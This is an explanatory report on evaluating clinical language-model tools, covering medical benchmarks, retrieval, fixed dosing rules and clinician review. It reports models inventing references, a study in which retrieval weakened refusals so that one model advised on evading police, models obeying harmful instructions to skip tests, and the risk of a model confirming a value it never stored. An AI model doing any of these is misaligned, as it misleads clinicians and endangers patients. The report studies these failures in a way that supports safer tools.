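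Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) found a larger lead for general models in *LiveMedBench*. They collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities in English and Chinese, turned the physicians' replies into marking criteria, and had a language model grade the answers of 38 models. GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%. The automated grades agreed only moderately with those of two physicians (a correlation of 0.54), so small differences between models mean little, but this gap is 13.6 percentage points.

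Yan and colleagues' results only weakly support their argument that medical models still do well for their size. They base it on MedGemma 27B (5.9%) roughly matching the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.4%), but Qwen3-14B, a general model with about half as many weights as MedGemma, scored 15.4%. Baichuan-M3 is a better example of a competitive medical model, but it has 235 billion weights and only just beat GPT-OSS 120B, a general model about half its size that scored 25.0%.

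The failures in *LiveMedBench* also cast doubt on whether training on more medical text would help much. Yan and colleagues had a language model classify the 100 worst answers from each of several leading models. Between 35% and 48% of these failures came from not applying medical knowledge to the particular patient, for example by overlooking a second illness. Missing knowledge accounted for at most 8%.

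Wang and colleagues tested nine general and eight medical models on three sets of medical questions and a task based on research abstracts. All the models had 9 billion weights or fewer, small enough for an emergency department to run locally. Microsoft's Phi3-small, a general model, scored highest on all three question sets, and Wang and colleagues concluded that emergency departments may not need medical fine-tuning.

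The comparison between the two groups isn't fair, however. All the models took the exam questions, although one of the "medical" models mainly picks out medical terms in Chinese text and others only summarise or simplify. In the general group, Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 26.7% on questions with four options, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This may point to a fault in the set-up.

Comparing Meta's Llama-3-8B with a medical version of it is a fairer test. The general model scored higher on all three question sets (57.5% to 53.7%, 59.7% to 57.2%, and 74.8% to 74.0%), so medical training doesn't always improve even on the base model. The quality of the training probably matters, since Google produced MedGemma, while this medical Llama is listed under a personal account on a model-sharing site.

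None of the tasks used real emergency records, but Wang and colleagues still recommend fine-tuning on local triage assessments, handover notes and discharge summaries. This is consistent with their results, because a model that does no better on exam questions after medical training can still learn how one department writes its notes.

### A vendor's comparison on clinical summaries

Kocaman's CLEVER study is closer to the discharge tool's work, and its results favour the medical model. Kocaman works for John Snow Labs, the company that trained the model. Doctors wrote 500 new test cases, and reviewers compared answers from the company's 8-billion-weight model and OpenAI's general model, GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. On the factual accuracy of clinical summaries, they preferred the medical model in 47% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 25%. For questions about a patient's notes, the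 figures were 35% and 24%. The study's headline figure, that doctors preferred the medical model "45% to 92% more often", is a range of ratios between such percentages. For example, the 92% comes from 48% against 25% on clinical relevance.

The design benefits from blind comparison and newly written cases. But the company hired the doctors, whom the article describes as external contractors in one place and as employees in another. The doctors also agreed poorly about factual accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figures for single reviewers ranged from −0.10 to 0.14, depending on the formula. Kocaman acknowledges that the company trained its model to be brief, which may have helped it on conciseness, one of the three qualities the doctors judged.

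The result gives hospitals a reason to try such a model, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. A preference doesn't show how many serious errors either model made, and a doctor could prefer the better of two summaries that both omit a lung nodule. The comparison was also with an old model, GPT-4o, which scored 5.1% on *LiveMedBench*, against 39.2% for GPT-5.2. There are now successors to GPT-5.2 as well.

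### Choosing a comparison for the discharge tool

A medical model has to beat the best general model the hospital could use instead. This is the best hosted model if the hospital's contracts allow an outside supplier to process patient records, or the best model its own computers can run if the records must stay on site. It also makes sense to test the medical model's base model, with clear instructions and no extra training, to see whether the fine-tuning helped. The hospital can run all the models on records from the same past hospital stays and count their serious errors.

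Suppose fine-tuning cuts the share of the invented hospital's drafts with a serious error from 1% to 0.5%. The 20,000 drafts would then contain 100 serious errors a year instead of 200, and doctors would need to catch 90% of them instead of 95% to stay within the limit of 10. If the model has learned only the hospital's style, doctors would still need to catch 95%.

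## Answering from retrieved medical sources

Retrieval could solve two problems that fine-tuning leaves. After a guideline changes, a fine-tuned model gives outdated advice until someone retrains it, and its answers don't cite a source that a doctor can check. A system with retrieval answers from a chosen collection of documents, so a hospital can update the advice by replacing a document, and each answer can cite the text it came from. But the process has several steps, and a failure at any of them can produce a wrong answer that still cites a reputable source.

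### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose Mrs Ellis's GP repeats her kidney test after she goes home and finds that her kidneys filter 40 millilitres a minute, well below normal. The GP asks a question-answering tool what weekly dose of methotrexate Mrs Ellis can take for rheumatoid arthritis. In this example, the current guideline says to halve the dose when the filtration rate is between 30 and 59 and to stop the drug below 30, so the tool should answer 7.5 mg.

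*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of how models answer from retrieved medical sources. It tested a typical retrieval system on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, and eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

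The developer first chooses a collection of documents and dates each one. This brings current guidance into the answers, but only if someone also removes the guidance it replaces. If an old edition of the methotrexate guideline stays in the collection, the tool can quote it accurately and still give the GP a dose that experts no longer recommend. Material from outside medicine causes other problems. Kim and colleagues followed common practice and included Wikipedia alongside research papers, guidelines and textbooks. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy, and the Llama model described her.

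The software next splits the documents into short passages, because the model can't process a whole library for each question. A split in the wrong place can separate text from information needed to interpret it. If the methotrexate dose table loses its heading, "Rheumatoid arthritis", nothing in the table shows which disease it covers, and doctors give much larger doses for some cancers. The discharge tool runs a similar risk if it searches a long record instead of reading all of it. The line about Mrs Ellis's lung nodule could end up in its own passage, which a search for "pneumonia" might never return.

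To search the passages, the software turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the question. It then compares the two lists, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (question · passage) ÷ (length of question × length of passage)

The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The question is (0.6, 0.8), a passage on methotrexate and the kidneys is (0.8, 0.6), and a passage on methotrexate and pregnancy is (1, 0). All three have a length of 1, so the kidney passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the pregnancy passage scores 0.60.

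The software ranks the passages by score and keeps the best few, 16 in Kim and colleagues' system. A high score means that a passage covers the same topic as the question, not that its evidence is good or that later research supports it. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* gives the example of stents for stable chest pain. A large trial, COURAGE, cast doubt on the practice, but for some years most papers still supported it, so a similarity search would have returned mostly papers with the older view. The article proposes giving extra weight to recent work and to stronger study designs. Recency alone would be a poor guide, since a small new study can be worse than a large old one.

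Even with a search model built for biomedicine, the experts judged only 22% of the 16 passages relevant on average, and for 31% of the questions they judged none relevant. Results were worse for exam-style questions than for patients' questions, probably because exam-style questions contain so much detail about the patient's history. The GP's question about Mrs Ellis would have the same problem if the GP pasted in her whole record.

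The language model then writes an answer from the question and the passages. If the passages include the right one, "7.5 mg" becomes a much more likely continuation. But the model can apply a correct passage to the wrong situation. GPT-4o correctly judged a level of 28 for the hormone prolactin to be normal without retrieval, but called it abnormal with retrieval because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that didn't fit the case. When asked for the safest single dose of Advil, it answered 400 mg, apparently because several retrieved studies had used that dose.

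Retrieval also gives the tool a basis for declining to answer. If the search finds nothing about methotrexate and kidney function, the tool can report that it has no source, and the GP will look elsewhere. Developers have to build and test this behaviour, because a language model given 16 irrelevant passages will usually write an answer anyway.

Finally, the tool attaches citations so that the GP can trace each claim. The models Kim and colleagues tested sometimes cited works that were not among the retrieved passages. These works made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. The researchers could not find 77% of Llama's extra references anywhere, so about 29% of all Llama's references may not exist, compared with just over 1% of GPT-4o's.

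A commercial product can largely prevent invented references by linking only to documents in its own collection. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three attribution errors. They did not check whether the references supported the claims, which is harder to do and matters more. OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 references per prompt, so few doctors will check this themselves.

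UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found failures of the more serious kind in OpenEvidence. The tool made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose, and answered a question about managing miscarriage with research that didn't apply. These examples don't establish how often such errors occur.

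OpenEvidence has since added a feature that grades each cited paper from A to D. The grade reflects the paper's quality, certainty and relevance, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*. It may help a doctor notice that an answer is based on animal studies. But it does not assess whether the answer represents the paper accurately, and a tool can misread an excellent trial.

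### How the failures combine

Suppose the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, the passage is current 98% of the time, and the model uses it faithfully 95% of the time. These rates are invented. A properly supported answer needs all three, so if the failures are independent:

0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.838

About 84% of answers are properly supported. Out of 1,000 questions, 900 get the right passage, 882 of those passages are current, and the model uses 838 of them faithfully. The other 162 answers have a fault, even though each step succeeds at least 90% of the time.

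The failures may not be independent. A question about a rare disease, for example, may be harder both to search for and to answer. If each rate applies to the full set of questions and the failures overlap as much as possible, 90% of answers are properly supported. If they never overlap, the figure is 83%. The assumption of independence therefore affects the result less than the weakest step does. With independent failures, raising the search success rate from 90% to 99% would bring the share of properly supported answers to 92%, while making every passage current would bring it only to 85.5%.

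Kim and colleagues' search returned at least one relevant passage for 69% of questions, and using that figure instead of the invented 90% lowers the total to 64%.

An answer can be right even when its citation doesn't support it. When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, 95.2% of its statements were correct, compared with 97.1% when the passage was relevant, presumably because it had learned the facts in training. The Llama model depended more on its sources, with 85.5% of its statements correct when the passage was irrelevant and 93.8% when it was relevant. A GP can't use an irrelevant citation to tell a correct dose from a wrong one.

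Abstaining raises the share of answers that are properly supported but leaves some questions unanswered. Suppose the tool detects 80 of the 100 failed searches and declines to answer those questions. It then gives 920 answers, of which 838 (91%) are properly supported. This assumes that the tool never declines when it has the right passage, which a hospital would also have to test.

### Answers with and without retrieval

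Kim and colleagues also had both models answer the same questions without retrieval, and the answers were slightly better. 68% of GPT-4o's answers contained no factual error without retrieval. Retrieval lowered this share by six percentage points, or about 12 of the 200 answers, and lowered Llama's by one point from 39.5%. Both models also left out slightly more of the essential information when they used retrieval.

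Retrieval helped in some cases, although the averages don't show it. When the search found a passage that supported an essential point and GPT-4o cited it, the model included the point 71.7% of the time, up from 68.2% without retrieval. When the search found no support for a point, the model became less likely to include it, even though it had often done so without retrieval. Irrelevant passages seem to make a model leave out information it would otherwise have included.

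Filtering out irrelevant passages and searching again with the model's first answer as the query both helped. With both changes, Llama's accuracy on sets of exam questions was up to 12 percentage points higher than without retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and nothing on three easier ones. The filter had to be trained on the experts' judgements, and even then it discarded about a third of the relevant passages.

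Both models are old, and a newer one may be less affected by a bad passage. But a newer model can also answer more questions correctly without retrieval, and Kim and colleagues found that retrieval helped least where the model already did well. They suggest testing a model with and without retrieval on a small set of questions before deciding whether to use retrieval. Even if the two versions are equally accurate, a hospital might prefer the one that gives sources, provided the sources support its answers.

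Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusals, as medical fine-tuning sometimes does. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the 11 gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of the increase, because the same model answered 7.9% of questions unsafely even when everything retrieved was harmless. One model used a document about police use of GPS trackers to give advice on evading the police.

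An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise documents looks so unlike the requests in safety training that the training loses some of its effect. The models they tested also drew on their own knowledge when instructed to use only the documents. The questions covered subjects such as malware and tailored financial advice, not medicine, and another language model judged the answers, so the rates of unsafe answers don't transfer to a clinical tool. The effect also varies by model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed below 1% when the documents were harmless. A good safety score for a model on its own therefore doesn't cover the same model when a hospital uses it with retrieval.

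### The dispute over OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI

In June 2026 two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether doctors get better answers from specialised products or from general models. Eric Oermann and colleagues, mostly at NYU Langone Health in New York, published the first in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. They compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a similar tool from the publisher Wolters Kluwer Health. The general models did better on all three tests.

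TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general models scored between 90.2% and 97.4% on 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams. The specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 89.6% and 88.4%. OpenEvidence answered three fewer questions correctly than the weakest general model. The difference was larger on 500 items from HealthBench, a test published by OpenAI, where the general models scored 77 to 88 out of 100 and the specialised tools scored 62.6 and 61.3. On 100 real questions from doctors, the specialised tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

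Three days after publication, OpenEvidence approached other researchers about a second comparison, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). In the resulting preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), doctors saw two answers side by side without knowing which system had written either. OpenEvidence beat all three general models on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness.

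| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100 that NYU doctors had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT | 620 that doctors had asked OpenEvidence |
| Public test questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench | 187 from HealthBench |
| Doctors who rated answers | 12, with three rating each answer to a real question | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
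| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web search for general models | Not mentioned in the press accounts | Switched on |
| Ties to vendors | OpenEvidence alleges that NYU was building a rival product | OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors; no author has an affiliation with it |

The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. Each study took its real questions from people who already used the kind of system that performed best in that study. Doctors probably learn what a tool handles well and ask it those questions. They also phrase their questions differently. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions tended to be short, while those in the second study were far longer.

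OpenEvidence objected to the first study mainly on the grounds of contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so general models may have been trained on the answers. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, said the company had chosen not to train on them. Peter Bonis of Wolters Kluwer Health objected that HealthBench answers are marked by language models, which tend to give higher marks to answers that resemble their own. Oermann and colleagues acknowledged the limits of the public tests. After peer reviewers raised the same concern, they had added the 100 private questions, which no model could have been trained on.

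The private questions drew objections too. OpenEvidence complained that the researchers hadn't explained how they selected them. UpToDate said the sample was small, was impossible to reproduce and lacked a rigorous standard for a correct answer. Spichak reports that the researchers released sample questions and their marking criteria, but not the full set. Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, still thought the private questions were the most compelling part of the study, although Ghassemi noted that the ratings would favour the more fluent general models.

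OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and demanded a retraction. It said the researchers had asked for direct software access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the university required. The refusal explains why the researchers had to type every question into the specialised tools by hand.

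OpenEvidence has not been consistent about public tests. In July, Nadler told Palmer that he would give researchers access only if they avoided multiple-choice benchmarks. In September, a new OpenEvidence model scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). The contamination argument may still be correct, but it applies equally to that score.

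Feng and colleagues addressed some of these problems in the second study. They fixed their statistical plan in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. OpenEvidence also did well among doctors who had no account with it and when its answer was the shorter of the two.

The survey's weaknesses are mostly in who took part and what they judged. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. They typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, too little time to look up much evidence. In the main analysis they couldn't see the citations, so they must have judged source quality, where OpenEvidence had its largest lead, from the wording of the answers. The general models also received little prompting, and a hospital could probably improve their answers with better instructions.

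OpenEvidence's lead is also smaller than "most accurate" suggests. In comparisons with GPT-5.5, doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time, GPT-5.5 more accurate 15% of the time, and the two about equal 40% of the time. OpenEvidence's average lead in accuracy (wins minus losses) over all the general models was 24.7 percentage points, but it fell to 9.6 when Feng and colleagues counted only the answers that doctors called "much better".

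The HealthBench results are the hardest to reconcile. OpenEvidence trailed on that test in the first study, but doctors preferred its answers to HealthBench questions in the second. Automated marking alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because when Feng and colleagues had language models judge the same pairs as the doctors, the models also generally rated OpenEvidence best. The first study marked each answer separately against fixed criteria, while the second compared pairs of answers, and the two used different versions of most systems. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Vinay Prasad, a doctor and commentator, dismissed the first study as obsolete by the time it was published, because its tests ended in February. The second was more up to date when it appeared, but OpenEvidence has since replaced its models.

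Neither study isolates the effect of retrieval. In the second, the general models could search the web, so they and OpenEvidence were both answering from retrieved sources. OpenEvidence's advantage in that study could come from its collection of sources, its search, its writing style or all three.

A third project looked more directly at dangerous answers. ARISE, a research network led by doctors from Stanford and Harvard, built a test called NOHARM from questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and rated how much harm each possible recommendation could do. Palmer reports severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for four specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, and in 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. Most were omissions of critical recommendations. UpToDate Expert AI was not included. Even OpenEvidence (2026), in a press release promoting the study, warned that the results had not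 been peer reviewed. The results favour the specialised tools on the measure that matters most to a hospital, but severe errors in 3% of cases are still far too many for a doctor to act on the answers unchecked.

Neither of the two rival studies measured harm to patients, nor did NOHARM, which rated the harm that answers could cause. To measure actual harm, Oermann suggested following the patients of doctors with and without access to these tools. Nadler suggested comparing readmissions, medical errors, malpractice claims and deaths across health systems that happened to adopt different tools.

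## Limiting the model with fixed rules and conventional software

Developers use fine-tuning and retrieval to make a model write correct text more often. They can also take some decisions away from the model. In this design, the language model reads or listens and fills in a form, and ordinary program code uses the form to determine what happens next. The code is deterministic, which means the same inputs always give the same result, so a team can test it thoroughly before any patient uses it. But the result will still be wrong if the model fills in the form incorrectly.

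### Forms and permitted values

Developers call the form a structured output. For a prescription, it might have separate fields for the drug, dose, unit and frequency, each with a list of permitted values. To enforce a list, the software sets the probability of every other value to zero before it picks one. Suppose the model is reading Mrs Ellis's record and gives "daily" a probability of 0.5, "weekly" 0.3 and all other wordings 0.2. If the field permits only "daily" and "weekly", the software rescales the two that remain:

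daily = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625

weekly = 0.3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375

The output now always fits the form, but the dangerous answer has become more likely. The list can prevent this error only if it contains medical knowledge. If the only frequency it permits for methotrexate in arthritis is "weekly", the model can't write "daily".

A list of allowed values that is too short can hide prescribing mistakes. If "weekly" is the only option for methotrexate and a doctor prescribes it daily by mistake, the form would change the entry to "weekly" and hide the error. Each field therefore needs a value such as "unclear" or "conflicts with the rule", which stops the process and sends the case to a clinician.

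Amazon Pharmacy tested an early version of this design on the directions that tell patients how to take a medicine (Pais, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024). It fine-tuned an early language model on 1,000 expert-annotated directions to pick out components such as the dose and frequency. Pharmacy rules then assembled the components into a complete direction, with safety checks on the result. On 1,200 prescriptions, the leading general models of the time produced 4.38 times as many near misses (errors that staff catch before they reach the patient) as this system. Those general models are now several generations old, so the ratio is of historical interest. When the system went into live use, near misses fell by 33%. This is an improvement only if staff were still catching the same share of errors, because uncaught errors don't count as near misses.

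### How UpDoc sets an insulin dose

UpDoc, a company founded by Stanford doctors, uses a similar design for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Their doses need frequent small adjustments (titration), but many patients see a doctor only every three to six months. UpDoc's app asks patients about their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and recent doses, by voice or text, and tells them how much insulin to take next. The FDA (2025) cleared the app as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025 (K253281).

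The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a Conversation Service, which the company calls the UpDoc Agent, and a separate Clinical Service. The patient's doctor chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The software computes each new dose from those settings, so the doctor approves the rule in advance and doesn't check each dose.

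The company's summary, which the FDA published with the clearance letter, lists further limits. By default, a dose can't change by more than 20% at a time, although the doctor can adjust this limit. Increases must be three to ten days apart, depending on the insulin. The software can reduce the dose every day, but repeated reductions trigger a review by the doctor. If the patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan covers, the software follows the plan. If the plan doesn't cover it, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

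A lock like this keeps the software within its intended use, but it also stops the patient's dose adjustments. Innolitics reports that, under the FDA's discussion paper, refusing too often would count as a failure in tests of whether a device stays within its scope. A hospital also has to decide whom to notify when the app locks, because a patient who is told to seek help may not do so.

The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with keypad entry. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests but no clinical study. The FDA does not report in its decision summary how often the conversation software records a spoken reading incorrectly.

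The FDA also approved in advance several kinds of change that UpDoc can make without a new application. After any such change, the software must keep its "deterministic insulin dosing logic" and pass every test. For example, UpDoc may add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. A new language could change how often the software misrecognises a spoken number, even if the dosing rule stays the same, so a hospital should ask for test results in each language its patients speak.

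### Whether the FDA cleared a language model

Neither FDA document contains the terms "language model" or "generative AI". The claim that the product uses a language model comes from the company's announcement of 25 June 2026, which called it the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026). This conflicts with the government spokesperson's later statement to MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative device.

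One possible explanation is that the company was announcing a different, newer clearance. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) left this possibility open in June, despite its title. By August, however, Innolitics was treating K253281 as the announced device, and the law firm Steptoe also dates the clearance to December. A newer clearance for a language model would make the spokesperson's statement even harder to explain.

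Alternatively, the version the FDA reviewed may have contained no language model. There is indirect evidence against this. Innolitics cites press reports from 2024 that UpDoc used several models, including GPT-4, and a company patent in which a language model collects the patient's readings and a fixed algorithm chooses the dose. Neither proves what was in the cleared version.

The most likely explanation is that the FDA classifies the device by the function it reviewed, calculating a dose, which isn't generative regardless of what software conducts the conversation. The discussion paper's definition of generative AI, which Eglovitch quotes, covers models that generate synthetic text, so a language model that writes replies to patients would meet it. The spokesperson's statement is therefore hard to defend if it refers to every part of the product. The FDA has not publicly explained the discrepancy.

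A hospital can treat the clearance as evidence about a dose calculator that accepts spoken and typed data, but not as evidence that the FDA tested how a language model talks to patients. The clearance covers only managing insulin, although UpDoc advertises a platform that also arranges laboratory tests and coordinates with care teams. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead the development of an autonomous clinical AI system. Steptoe expects each later product to give the model slightly more of the decision.

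Software can also set doses without conversation and with less involvement from doctors. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) describes an app that recommends insulin doses from glucose-sensor data. According to the company, doctors don't have to enter the initial settings or approve each dose.

### The trial behind the product

UpDoc's announcement links its platform to a Stanford trial led by the company's founders and reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023). The trial randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to two groups for eight weeks. Half talked each day to a program on an Amazon smart speaker, and the program adjusted their insulin under a plan their clinician had chosen. The others had their usual care and a speaker that reminded them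 to fill in a log.

| Result after eight weeks | Speaker program | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target blood sugar | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

The differences are large, and the last two rows suggest that patients can safely have much more frequent adjustments. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. None of the 16 people who used the program had severe low blood sugar, but the true risk over eight weeks could still be as high as about 17% (the upper 95% limit). Most of the data came from the patients themselves. Average blood sugar also rose in the usual-care group, which Nayak and colleagues acknowledge may have exaggerated the benefit.

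The trial tested a program that the researchers describe as "rules based and deterministic", not a generative model. They finished building it in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) presents the trial's results as findings about UpDoc's technology, although it notes that the company was founded three months after the trial ended. The results support frequent adjustment under a fixed rule. It would take a new trial to show whether patients do as well when a language model collects the readings.

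### A correct rule and a wrong reading

Innolitics points out that if the dose rule is deterministic, the main remaining risk is that the model will pass it the wrong facts. The following case is invented, and its numbers are not dosing advice.

Mr Hale takes 20 units of long-acting insulin every evening. His doctor has set this rule, based on his blood sugar before breakfast:

- If today's reading is below 70 mg/dL, reduce the dose by 4 units.
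- Otherwise, if the last three readings average more than 130, increase the dose by 2 units.
- Otherwise, keep the dose the same.

His readings on the last two mornings were 148 and 152. Today he tells the app, "I was 162 after dinner last night and 62 this morning." The model enters 162 as the reading before breakfast.

correct reading: 62 is below 70, so 20 − 4 = 16 units

wrong reading: (148 + 152 + 162) ÷ 3 = 154, so 20 + 2 = 22 units

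Mr Hale's blood sugar is already low, and the app tells him to take 6 units more than the rule intends. A severe drop overnight could leave him unconscious. Most of the checks that a developer might add would miss the error:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The reading is a whole number in mg/dL | Passes |
| The reading is between 20 and 600 | Passes |
| The reading is close to recent ones | Passes, because 162 is closer to them than the true value |
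| The dose changes by no more than 20% (16 to 24 units) | Passes |
| The app reads back "Before breakfast today: 162. Is that right?" | Catches the error if Mr Hale is paying attention |
| The software compares the reading with his glucose meter | Catches the error, because the meter recorded 62 |

Testing the dose rule more thoroughly wouldn't help either. Three whole-number readings between 20 and 600 have 581³ (about 196 million) possible combinations. A computer could test them all in minutes and find no fault, because 22 units is the right answer for the reading the rule received.

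The checks that miss Mr Hale's error still catch other mistakes. If he normally measured his blood sugar in mmol/L, the unit used in Britain, and reported 9, the range check would reject it as an impossible reading in mg/dL. Innolitics reports that the FDA's discussion paper proposes testing how devices handle unit conversions and implausible values.

The read-back has to come from ordinary code that displays the value stored in the form. If the language model writes the confirmation, it may correctly repeat "62 this morning" from the conversation while the form still contains 162, and Mr Hale would approve an entry he was never shown. The read-back also needs to include the time of day, because he did have a reading of 162 and might agree to "162" on its own.

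Patients will also miss some mistakes in read-backs, especially after months of correct ones. Suppose the model records one reading in 500 incorrectly and patients notice nine of every ten mistakes. A service with 10,000 check-ins a day would make 20 mistakes a day and pass two to the dose rule. A direct connection to the meter avoids this because the number never passes through the conversation. UpDoc can receive readings this way, but patients can also speak or type them. Innolitics thinks the product probably asks patients to confirm their data, though the FDA doesn't mention this step in its decision summary.

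### Rules compared with instructions in the prompt

Limits are much easier to write into the prompt (the instructions the model receives with each task) than to build in software. But prompt instructions only make some outputs less likely, while software rules can block them.

In a study published in *Communications Medicine* on 26 September 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai measured how much a short safety reminder helps. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* reports that they gave 20 language models instructions that could endanger patients, such as skipping recommended blood tests to reduce workload. Some versions presented the instruction as urgent or as a supervisor's order. The cases included 501 variations of 50 clinical scenarios and 100 cases adapted from hospital discharge summaries. Each model had to choose one of four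 actions, including obeying the instruction, keeping the recommended tests and asking a clinician for help.

The reminder reduced the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, a relative reduction of about 40%. The rate fell in 19 of the 20 models. Both percentages come from cases designed to put the models under pressure, so they don't show how often a hospital's discharge summaries would contain a harmful choice.

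The models in this study could choose only from a short list of permitted actions, but the list didn't stop them from choosing a harmful one. A fixed rule about the blood tests could have stopped them. If a program copies every recommended test into the follow-up plan, the model can't leave one out, whatever instructions a supervisor sends.

However, rules protect only against problems the developer has foreseen. A reminder may help with the rest and is easy to add, so it makes sense to use both. The difference between them matters most when a supplier updates its model, because the program that copies the tests will work as before, but the reminder may affect the new model differently. The researchers recommend repeating automated safety tests after every update.

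### Rules for the discharge tool

The hypothetical hospital's tool makes serious errors in 200 of its 20,000 drafts a year. Suppose that 80 of these drafts give a wrong detail about a medicine, 60 include a made-up result and 60 leave out a follow-up, and that the hospital adds a rule for each type of error. The number of errors each rule prevents is also hypothetical.

| Serious error | Rule | Errors before | Prevented | Remaining |
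|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine detail | Program copies the medicines list from the prescribing system | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Invented result | Program rejects any result without a matching dated entry in the record | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Missing follow-up | Program lists the follow-up recommended in scan reports | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 200 | 150 | 50 |

The rule about results has to compare dates. "Kidney function had returned to normal by discharge" could link to Mrs Ellis's kidney test from the first day, and a program that checked only for a link would accept it. If the program also requires a result from near the day of discharge, it will reject the sentence, but it will also reject true sentences about results that were never entered in the record.

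The follow-up rule prevents the smallest share of errors because radiologists usually write their recommendations in ordinary prose. Software has to interpret the report to find them, and it can miss one just as the drafting model did. If radiologists entered each recommended scan in its own field, a simple program could copy it into the summary.

With 50 serious errors left and a limit of 10, doctors would have to catch 80% of them instead of 95%. But the remaining errors may be harder to catch. Missing follow-up makes up 60% of them, up from 30% of the original errors, and a doctor can't find a missing scan by reading the draft alone.

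## Designing clinician review

With the fixed rules in place, the hypothetical hospital's doctors still have to catch 40 of the 50 serious errors in its drafts each year. Whether they do depends partly on who reviews the drafts, when they do it, and how much information and time they have. The five common ways of organising review differ in what can reach a patient unchecked.

### The clinician edits and signs a draft

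The discharge tool uses the simplest arrangement. A doctor who treated the patient checks the draft against the record, corrects it and signs it. The software sends the summary to the GP only after the doctor signs it. But a doctor can sign without opening the record, and any error the doctor misses reaches the GP in a signed summary.

In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) compared editing AI drafts with writing from scratch. The researchers randomly assigned seventeen doctors in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital to one of the two methods. Each doctor completed a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated patients. Specialists then rated each document from 0 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

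| | AI draft, edited | Written by a doctor | AI draft, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

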